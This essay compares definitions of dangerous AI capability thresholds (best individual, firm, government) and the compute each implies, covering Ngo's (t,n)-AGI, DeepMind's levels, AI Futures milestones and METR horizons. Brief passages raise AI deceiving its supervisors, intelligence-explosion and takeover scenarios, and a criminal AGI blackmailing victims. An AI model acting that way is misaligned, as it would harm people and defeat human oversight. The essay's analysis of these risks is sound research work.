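# Dangerous AI measured against a person, a firm or a government: the competing definitions and the compute each implies

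## What a capability threshold compares, and how compute is counted

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which people treat an AI system as dangerous or extra rules apply to it. AI companies write such thresholds into their safety policies, legislators put rough stand-ins for them into laws, and researchers who warn of catastrophe use them to specify what they fear. Ability has no natural unit, so thresholds commonly work by comparison with people. The system counts as dangerous once it matches or beats the chosen standard, which may be a typical worker, the best living expert, a large firm, a government or everyone together.

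An AI that outperforms every individual scientist alive may well still lose to a ministry with ten thousand staff or a company that builds aircraft. A danger threshold set at the best individual will therefore be reached earlier than one set at the ministry, perhaps much earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It excludes companies and the scientific community, although they perform tasks that no individual can. By contrast, *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from the research group AI Impacts, treats organisations as the familiar case of something that routinely outperforms a single person. Its preliminary look at the evidence suggests that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence head to head.

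How much earlier depends on the work. *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that corporations can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work divides into many human-sized pieces. Adding people does much less for speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a commentary on Bostrom's later book, describes companies and governments as slow compared with their own members, and notes that on some problems ten people working in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. An AI might thus respond to an hour's news better than a ministry does long before it could plan a country's flood defences as well as that ministry.

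A badly placed threshold also does damage once it becomes law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, calls this "governance misspecification": lawmakers regulate a term that stands in for the danger, and the term then stops matching the danger. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective.

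### Whom, at what, and with how much time

Anyone who writes a definition of this kind chooses, often without noticing, whom the AI must beat, on which tasks, and how much time and money each side gets.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI about as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks, differ in which people they compare the AI with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares "high-level machine intelligence", which has to do most jobs as well as a typical human, with a stricter definition from recent forecasting models, which requires an AI to match domain experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the median human for AGI and large collectives of experts for artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that people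 differ so much at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no "human level" to reach, and that some supposedly human-level definitions describe what a large collection of top experts could do together.

Even for one narrow skill, it can be unclear whether a program is superhuman. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia in X-ray images, beat three of the four radiologists in its study. *Superhuman isn't well specified* points out that this made it better than 99% of humanity, since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, and better than roughly 75% of radiologists. Whether it counts as superhuman depends on how much it matters that it did not beat the fourth.

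A threshold also depends on which tasks it covers. The definition in OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open what counts as valuable and how much is "most". A threshold with a long list of tasks can be met too late because an AI fails at tasks that are irrelevant to the danger. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* notes that an AI that cannot turn a Rubik's cube can pay or persuade somebody to turn it, so its inability does little to make it safer. One word can also cover several tasks. Persuasion includes getting people to give five dollars and getting them to join a monastery, and a system might be better than any fundraiser at the first and hopeless at the second.

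Time and money are the easiest parts of the comparison to forget. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker gets about 64%. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times before choosing an answer, at a cost of around $3,000 per puzzle, against about $5 for a human. It was superhuman in accuracy but far too expensive to replace a human worker. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* stresses that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, so this verdict will soon be out of date.

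### Ngo's notation: t-AGI and (t,n)-AGI

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed writing two of these choices as numbers in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A t-AGI is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to beat experts at trivia, recognising objects in pictures, telling whether a sentence is grammatical and guessing what happens when someone pushes a string. A 1-minute AGI also has to beat them at answering questions about a short text or video, reasoning with common sense, justifying an opinion and doing simple jobs on a computer, such as blurring a photograph. A 1-hour AGI has to beat them at exams and most white-collar tasks, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system. A 1-year AGI would need to beat experts at "basically everything". Some projects, such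 as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people far longer than a year, but Ngo thinks people can almost always split them into parts that do not require the whole picture.

He chose time because he thinks staying coherent for long periods is very hard, for both people and machines. Long tasks are also less like anything in an AI's training, and training on them takes more compute and calendar time. He chose experts because most people have so little experience with most tasks that "beating most humans at chess" means almost nothing.

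Ngo confirmed in the discussion under his post that the framework compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time, so an AI that takes a week over one-hour tasks still qualifies as a 1-hour AGI. The time limit also leaves out the years people spend learning before the task begins, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to this. He gave the example of the physicist Edward Witten, who can answer some questions about string theory in one second, far beyond what AI could then manage, because of intuitions that took him decades to build. Byrnes had himself spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and could afterwards answer questions about it instantly. Ngo replied that a month of new lidar research is a one-month task, and that it is unfair to test an AI on exactly what the expert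 has just spent the month studying.

Byrnes's other complaint seems to me harder to shake off in substance, because it concerns whether length tracks difficulty at all.

One commenter expected AI to be able to summarise a ten-thousand-page book far sooner than it could invent a new lidar, though each takes a person about a month. Ngo granted that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. Another commenter asked how to classify a system that performs like a 1-second AGI on some tasks and a 1-day AGI on others. The word "most" in the definition gives only a crude answer, and a system with a modest t can still be formidable at one dangerous task.

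Ngo adds a second number for groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. The ministry in the opening example becomes roughly a (1 year, 10,000) threshold, and the best individual scientist a (1 year, 1) threshold. The latter is stricter than 1-year AGI, which has to beat only most experts. Ngo typically pictures superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

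One reader objected that eight billion people cannot in practice collaborate on anything for a year, so nobody could measure the bar. Even among much smaller groups, if each is judged by how it would really perform, poor coordination may make a larger group easier to beat than a smaller one. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by crediting a group with the best it could hypothetically achieve under good coordination, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. Extra members then never lower the bar, but the comparison is with an idealized group and not a real one.

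Ngo also expects that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human on tasks that take only time t. For example, the first system to match experts on hundred-minute tasks would far outperform everyone on one-minute tasks. He gives no derivation, but the claim partly follows from his definition. Wherever extra time helps, a system that beats most experts when they have a hundred minutes will beat them by more when they have one. For the system to beat the very best experts too, having a hundred times longer must improve performance by more than the gap between most experts and the best. This is plausible for writing a short computer program, but much less so for recognising a face, where nobody gains from a hundred minutes. Witten's one-second answers are also a problem for the claim. If it is broadly right, no AI will ever simply equal a human, because by the time it keeps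 up on year-long projects, it will be far ahead on anything that takes a few days.

### What the notation leaves out

Neither t nor n measures the contestants' assets or legal powers. A ministry can tax, license and prosecute, and a large firm has factories, credit and contracts. Ten thousand people need not have any of these, so an AI that beats them at cognitive tasks has not shown that it could defeat a ministry in a real-world contest.

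For this reason, *Not all capabilities will be created equal* puts the danger line at "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents whose practical strategy beats that of even the most capable human groups. Strategy here is the sort of skill that leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen have. One commenter assumed that humanity would not yet have lost if such an agent were on his laptop with little money and no power. The reply was that an agent on a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups. The commenter accepted that superhuman strategy plus, say, $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

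That reply makes the definition match the danger more closely but makes it much harder to test. The same program can cross the threshold when someone gives it a bank account, and examining the program alone would not reveal the change. Ngo's notation can describe a property of the AI itself. Leaving out resources also matters less if an AI can quickly turn ability into resources, since raising money and recruiting allies are themselves cognitive tasks, and founding a startup is on his one-month list. How quickly an AI could do this despite laws, banks and suspicious people accounts for much of the disagreement between those who would sound the alarm at the level of the best individual and those who would wait for the level of a firm or a state.

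### Counting compute

The notation also omits the AI's compute budget. Ngo suggests that the principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power that a system needs, but he sets this aside because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible fraction. This is reasonable for one copy doing one task, but less so when n is in the thousands or billions, because the number of copies may then determine the result.

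Compute is counted as a total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second and so completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

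Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to create a model. Heim and Koessler count only the main training run, called pre-training, and leave out later fine-tuning, which at the time usually took around 1% as much compute. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts both. The narrower count becomes less reliable as developers move compute away from pre-training. Running compute, also called inference compute, is the computing power used to run the finished model.

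A small example shows what each kind of compute provides. A language model has N adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from D tokens of text, each a word or part of a word. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) approximates training compute as 6 × N × D operations and running compute as 2 × N operations per token. Suppose that a working copy produces ten tokens a second, and ignore the memory limits and idle time that slow real machines. All the figures below are invented.

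| Case | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Computer that runs the model | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,000 |
| Ten times the running compute | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10,000 |
| Ten times the training compute | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | about 320 |

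With ten times the running compute, the owner can run 10,000 copies of the model instead of 1,000, or the original 1,000 at ten times the speed if the hardware allows it, but each copy is only as able as before. Ten times the training compute produces a better model, but the owner can run fewer copies of it on the same running compute because a larger model takes more compute to run. The improvement follows from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, which gives the model's prediction error as L = E + A·N⁻ᵃ + B·D⁻ᵇ. The last two terms shrink as the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) grow, while E is the error that remains however large they get. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, but the formula does not predict whether a model will beat experts.

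In Ngo's terms, training compute mainly determines how large t can get, and running compute how large n can get. The division isn't strict, because a model can also use running compute to think for longer or to try a problem many times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that using ten times more running compute on a task usually gives about the same benefit as three to ten times more pre-training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from a test of doctoral-level science questions, where a model with a tenth of the training compute matched its larger rival by using 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000. Beyond some point, extra thinking adds nothing. It also reduces the number of copies that can run at once. If every answer takes fourteen times as many tokens, the computer that supported 1,000 workers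 in the table supports about 70.

Better algorithms complicate the count further, since they get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the operations performed by the gain from the algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls this the compute-equivalent gain, f(C), where the old algorithm needs compute C to reach some performance and the new one needs only C/f(C). If f(C) is 4, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new algorithm counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, the amount the old one would need. This puts progress in chips, spending and software on one scale, usually measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

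The C in f(C) matters because the savings from an algorithmic improvement can depend on the scale of the model. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of a trick that might save a factor of two on a tiny model and a factor of ten on an enormous one. A single multiplier is therefore accurate only near the scale where someone measured it. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure. *GATE* also raises the possibility that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they produce new ones. If so, a tenfold rise in effective compute could allow ten times as many copies of today's AI to run, but bring AI much less close to beating the best scientist than a tenfold larger training run would.

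## The best single human as the measure

Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compares the machine with individual people, field by field, including in scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excludes the scientific community because it is not an intellect and because it does much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. He leaves open whether the superintelligence runs on one computer or many, and whether it has conscious experiences.

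Researchers at Google DeepMind later turned the comparison into a scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by how they perform against people on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The top level, artificial superintelligence, "outperforms 100% of humans". The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question, so CheXNet, the X-ray program, would rank against radiologists.

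A percentile ranks people one by one, so "100% of humans" means every individual, not humanity combined. Morris and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. They count it as superhuman at that single task because it does better than the world's top scientists. Their scale does not include research institutes.

According to *Levels of AGI*, many of the most extreme risks are likely to emerge at its top two levels, which start at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. For example, an AI that outperforms its human operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them. At the Expert level, the paper puts more emphasis on lost jobs and economic disruption. But deception depends on whether the AI can outwit the people supervising it, who will rarely be the best in the world at anything. On that reasoning, a badly supervised system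 could become dangerous well below the 99th percentile, and a well-supervised one perhaps only above it.

Morris and colleagues propose no test for their levels, but they want one that people keep extending, because nobody can list every task a general intelligence might do. A system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks, though probably not all of them. They also leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Allowing tools would raise the standard, since a programmer with a good AI assistant is harder to beat than one without.

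Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Penguin's description of the book refers to machines "smarter than any person". *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the book's website, gives AIs that are "deeply and generally smarter than any human" as one possible meaning of general intelligence. Another page, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains "smarter" by defining intelligence as whatever does the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome.

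Prediction can be scored objectively by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the sky is blue, a forecaster who gave that outcome 80% scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, and one who gave it 50% scores −0.69. Scores nearer zero are better. Forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs, and their total score is the same whether they are asked about colour and rain together or separately, because the logarithms add. Steering has no universal score. Two generals may be equally skilled and want opposite results, so a tester has to fix the goal first, as the rules of chess do.

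Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the stock market predicts short-term share prices across a wide range of companies far better than any individual can. The market is a large group of people, and it has done this for a long time without threatening anyone's survival. Beating every individual at one kind of prediction is therefore a poor sign of danger, and their warning depends on AI being "generally" better than any individual.

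### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The most detailed definitions of this type come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It largely avoids the term AGI and defines five milestones, each with a test. "AI R&D" is research and development on AI itself, and an "AGI project" is a company or programme trying to build AGI.

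| Milestone | Wording | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff" | Using 5% of the project's compute and no human coders, it keeps the project going as fast as human coders without AI would |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete" | Using 1% of the compute, it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff whose every member is as skilled as the top researcher; it must also be an AC |
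| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Its lead over the project's top human researcher is "2x greater than the gap" between that person and the median researcher | Same compute limits as the SAR |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote-work jobs, and any tenth of them on half the country's AI compute |
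| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Its lead over the best humans is "2x greater than the gap" between them and the median professional | Same resources and jobs, at that higher quality |

The "2x" compares gaps measured in standard deviations. The forecasters imagine drawing infinitely many researchers from the process that produced the real ones, find the AI's percentile among them, and convert it into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. If *s* is that number, a SIAR satisfies *s*(SIAR) − *s*(top) = 2 × (*s*(top) − *s*(median)). Since *s*(median) is zero, the SIAR must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top researcher.

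Suppose the project employs 1,000 researchers and the top one is at about the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The SIAR must then reach about 9.3 standard deviations, which roughly one person in 10²⁰ would attain. With 100 researchers, the top one is only about 2.3 standard deviations out and the SIAR needs 7.0, or one person in several hundred billion. The milestone therefore depends on the size of the staff, which is odd for a measure of the AI. For ASI, the forecasters deal with this by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the profession in question. No test could include a person as rare as either calculation requires, so the milestone relies on extending the bell curve far past anyone who has ever lived.

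Some of these tests also require the AI to do the work of many people. If the United States had 20 million remote-work jobs (an invented round number), a TED-AI would have to do two million of them at once on half the country's AI compute. The definition mentions individual experts, but an AI that matched every expert would still fail if it ran too slowly or expensively to fill those jobs. The forecasters' earlier definition explicitly required a SAR to match the project's best researchers sped up thirtyfold and thirty times more numerous, which is 900 times their labour. The current definition drops both multipliers.

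### Why danger might start with the best researcher

The argument for setting the danger threshold at the level of the best individual is that an AI this capable may quickly lead to one that can defeat a large company or an army.

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the potential of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought science would then develop explosively and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Bostrom argues that funding would jump once AI reached human level, because each further improvement would be worth so much more. He adds that faster chips alone would produce what he calls weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster.

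The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, places the critical threshold at AI systems as competent as human AI researchers at AI research. He thinks runaway growth in ability would probably follow, and that it has arguably begun.

The argument for this measure starts with an AI that becomes as good at AI research as the best human researchers. Since it is software, its owner can run many copies, and an AI that excels in one field can pass its skill to others without repeating the training. Research speeds up and produces an AI that is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats. Several rounds later the AI can outperform a firm, and later still perhaps a government. If the rounds are short, a threshold set at the level of a firm leaves almost no time to act.

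This argument depends more on the number of copies than its usual wording suggests. One AI that equals the best researcher and works at human speed would make a project with a staff of a thousand only a little faster. To transform the pace of research, the AI must run in many copies, work much faster than people or be much better than the best person, and "as good as the best researcher" implies none of these.

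The AI Futures Project separates the skill of coding from "research taste", its term for choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a project run experiments sooner, but experiments need compute, and a project with unlimited coders soon runs out of it. Better taste gets more from each experiment. The forecasters therefore expect taste to drive any intelligence explosion, and coding to matter less as compute becomes the limit.

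Even with excellent taste, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The key quantity is *b*, the time one doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Each doubling is faster than the last if *b* is below 1 and slower if *b* is above 1. The forecasters compute it as *b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1), where *r* measures the returns to research effort.

Their *AI 2027* model used values of *r* that put *b* at about 0.7. Their newer median estimates put it at about 1.2 if taste is the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at 0.7 and about 13 years at 1.2. The doublings get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and in 17% they are at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. These figures leave out extra compute and better coding, both of which speed up progress in the full model.

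The full model's outcomes range from a few months between the SAR and ASI to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute arrives. It gives a 26% chance of less than a year between automated coding and ASI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raises that to 30% in his overall judgement, partly because the model omits the automation of chip design and manufacture. The forecasters stress that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Still, a one-in-four chance of having less than a year is a good reason to set the alarm at the best researcher, even for someone who expects slow progress.

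The argument supports a narrower threshold than most of the definitions above. On this reasoning, an AI that is superb at AI research could be dangerous even if it is hopeless at diplomacy or law and fails Bostrom's definition in most fields. Several AI companies include thresholds for automated research in their safety policies.

A sceptic can also accept the whole cycle and still question what follows from it. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, leaves open whether a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. It also raises the question of what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The feedback argument shows how an AI might become far more capable than individuals, but gives little indication of how much more capable it must be to win.

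### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

When the AI Futures Project published its model in late 2025, it said the real speed-up from AI was unclear. Anthropic's researchers reported in a survey that AI had more than doubled their productivity, but a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that people systematically overestimate how much AI assistance helps them.

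In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does that work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

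Large shares like these can bring only modest gains in speed. Suppose Claude's 26% used to take 26% of the time and now takes none, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then takes 74% as long, so it runs about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to remove half of the time. Similarly, if programming took 40% of a project's time, instant programming would make the project about 1.7 times as fast, or less if people then had to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of pace.

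Outside measurements of AI capabilities show no sharp acceleration either. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. This is weak evidence about the loop itself, because spending on compute grew over the same period and harder problems may have offset much of any speed AI added.

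*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) provides more direct evidence on taste. The researchers gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the original authors are not neutral judges of a rival answer. Still, the agents succeeded and failed where the AI Futures Project's division between coding and taste would suggest.

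OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026).

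Together, these results place AI near the automated coder milestone and some way short of the superhuman researcher. They cannot show how quickly a superhuman researcher would lead to the higher milestones, because no project has reached that stage yet.

### Ten fields and ten champions

The phrase "the best human" is ambiguous in another way, as Aguirre shows in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay. He defines full AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new ones. No single person meets that standard, so he compares full AGI with a large collection of experts. He suggests imagining the ten most knowledgeable and competent people the reader knows of, including chief executives, scientists, engineers and political leaders, combined into one tireless person who speaks 100 languages and works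 for less than the minimum wage.

Suppose ten people are each the world champion in a different field, such as law, chemistry, medicine, programming or finance. Each scores 100 in their own field and 40 in each of the other nine, for a total of 460. An AI that scores 50 in all ten fields totals 500, more than any of the champions, and might fairly count as "smarter than any person". But the champion beats it in every field, so a company that employed all ten would have no reason to consult it.

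An AI that matches the best human in each field scores 100 in all ten. It equals each champion in that person's specialty and is far ahead of them in every other field. It also equals the whole group on any question that belongs to a single field, because the group's best answer there is its champion's. The definitions "smarter than any person" and "as good as the best person at everything" sound nearly alike, but they differ here by a factor of two in score, and only the second requires the AI to match the group.

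Whether it is equal on larger projects depends on how the parts of the work are connected. Suppose a project has ten parts, one in each field, and each part takes an expert a week.

| Project | Ten champions | One AI at human speed | One AI at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts are independent | 1 week | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| Each part needs the previous result, and briefing the next expert takes half a week | 14.5 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 week |

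Ten champions easily beat a single AI when the parts of a task are independent, because they can all work at once. When the parts depend on each other, the AI wins even at human speed, because it never has to brief a colleague. Ten copies of the AI would also finish the independent parts in a week, but they would help little with the dependent parts, where a faster AI would be more useful than extra copies.

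The AI also has an advantage on problems that fall between fields. For the group to notice that a finding in chemistry changes a legal question, two people who each know little of the other's subject must have the right conversation, while the AI knows both subjects. Ten fields form 45 pairs, and 100 fields form 4,950, far more than any team could talk through.

Aguirre's point has a limit, because an AI that equals the best person in every field has the breadth of a large group but not necessarily its capacity. The group it matches has one person per field, while a large software company employs thousands of programmers. The size of that group also depends on how finely one divides the fields. If chemistry becomes fifty specialties, the same AI must match fifty chemists. Read strictly, "the best human at every task" compares the AI with as many people as there are kinds of task.

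Aguirre's examples of danger depend on both breadth and capacity. He describes a crime syndicate whose AGI could hack, impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once while keeping up with the police. One all-round expert working at human speed could plan this but could not attend to thousands of victims at once. His definition of superintelligence goes further, requiring the AI to outperform collective human expertise. As a baseline, he pictures many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

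### METR's time horizons

METR publishes the closest thing to a measurement of AI against one person. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each takes people with the relevant skills. It then runs the AI on the tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

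In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model's chance of success on a task that takes people *T* hours is 1/(1 + *T*/*h*), where *h* is the horizon. If *h* is four hours, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability would give the same model a horizon of one hour. The calculation does not use the AI's own running time, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the AI worked for four hours.

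In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the task length at which a model fails half the time, its time horizon, as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), then added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires plenty of tasks on which the model fails, so the estimate is very imprecise for a model that completes most of the longest ones.

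The AI Futures Project builds its forecast of automated coding on this trend and adds a guess about what horizon an automated coder would have. It doubts that the horizon can keep doubling at a steady rate until then. On the natural reading, a horizon of *X* means that a person is the better choice for tasks much longer than *X* and the AI is the better choice for tasks much shorter. An AI that beats people at every length would then have an infinite horizon, which no finite number of doublings can reach. For such an AI to exist, the doublings must eventually get faster, or the trend must jump. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. The forecasters acknowledge that this argument depends on how the horizon is interpreted, and their model also allows a steady trend.

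METR's time horizon is too easy a test of "the best single human", because METR times skilled people rather than champions and requires only a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. Its tasks are almost all software, so it shows little about persuasion, negotiation or command. In the notation of (t,n)-AGI, it gives a rough value of t for n = 1 but no information about larger n, because METR does not test a thousand copies on a project that takes a thousand people. Two models with the same sixteen-hour horizon could therefore have very different effects on a firm, if copies of one can divide up a year's work and copies of the other keep overwriting each other's code.

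## A large firm or research field as the measure: Google DeepMind's definition

METR tests models on tasks for one person, however long those tasks are. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set their threshold for superintelligence at the level of a group about as large as a major corporation or an entire specialised research field.

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI far lower, at roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level of the scale by Morris and colleagues, but the match is loose, because that scale compares systems only with skilled people. A Competent system must draft a contract about as well as a middling lawyer, whereas the median human cannot draft one. On either reading, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be far above human level at many tasks, because current models already are and mainly lack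 breadth. ASI must be superhuman at virtually all tasks of human interest, which rules out programs that excel at one thing, such as AlphaFold (proteins) or AlphaGo (the board game Go).

They keep both definitions informal because they think of intelligence as a continuum. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed a measure of it in 2007, which scores an agent π by its success on every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

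Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is a task, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect on it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple tasks count for more, so one with a 20-bit description carries 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit description. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method finds the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use it only to support the picture of AGI and ASI as two regions on one line. The top of that line is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully run. Even if someone could calculate the score, it would not show whether an AI outperforms an aircraft maker, because two agents with the same score can be good at quite different things.

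### What each clause does

Genewein and colleagues describe a concrete minimum for ASI. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it must finish in about a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 experts would do 200,000 years of skilled work, while the AI would have about one year at most. In Ngo's notation this is roughly a (10 years, 20,000)-AGI with an added time limit, which Ngo's definition doesn't include.

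The definition fixes the technology people may use at a set date because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. Without a date, people could hypothetically match ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. A milder version of the problem already exists. A company that uses an AI model can usually do whatever the model does alone, so a model would rarely outperform the companies that use it.

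Genewein and colleagues judge, without giving an argument, that a group starting from 2010 could not build ASI within its ten years. The world's computer industry, which employed far more than tens of thousands of people, had not built it by 2020. This is at most weak evidence for their judgment, because the industry was neither well coordinated nor working on a single problem.

A fixed date keeps the standard stable but makes it a poorer guide to danger, because whether an AI could defeat its contemporaries depends partly on their tools. An AI that could break into any company with 2010 technology might fail against a 2030 company whose own AI constantly searches for weaknesses. Bostrom's book has the same drawback because it measures collective superintelligence against the early twenty-first century.

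Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with a group of people partly because a single ASI could consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They chose a high bar so that they would not have to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. They judge the human group by the best result it could achieve and draw its members from the whole world population, so the standard is never lower than the best single person's performance, and it equals that performance wherever teamwork adds nothing.

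The time condition fits some tasks badly. Genewein and colleagues list the pace of the physical world among the limits on any ASI, because experiments on organisms and economies run in real time unless a good enough simulation can replace them. If a ten-year project includes more than one year of unavoidable waiting, no system can finish it in one year, however fast it thinks. An ASI would therefore fail the condition with most new drugs, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A factor of ten makes sense for thinking, and the words "virtually all" leave some room for exceptions.

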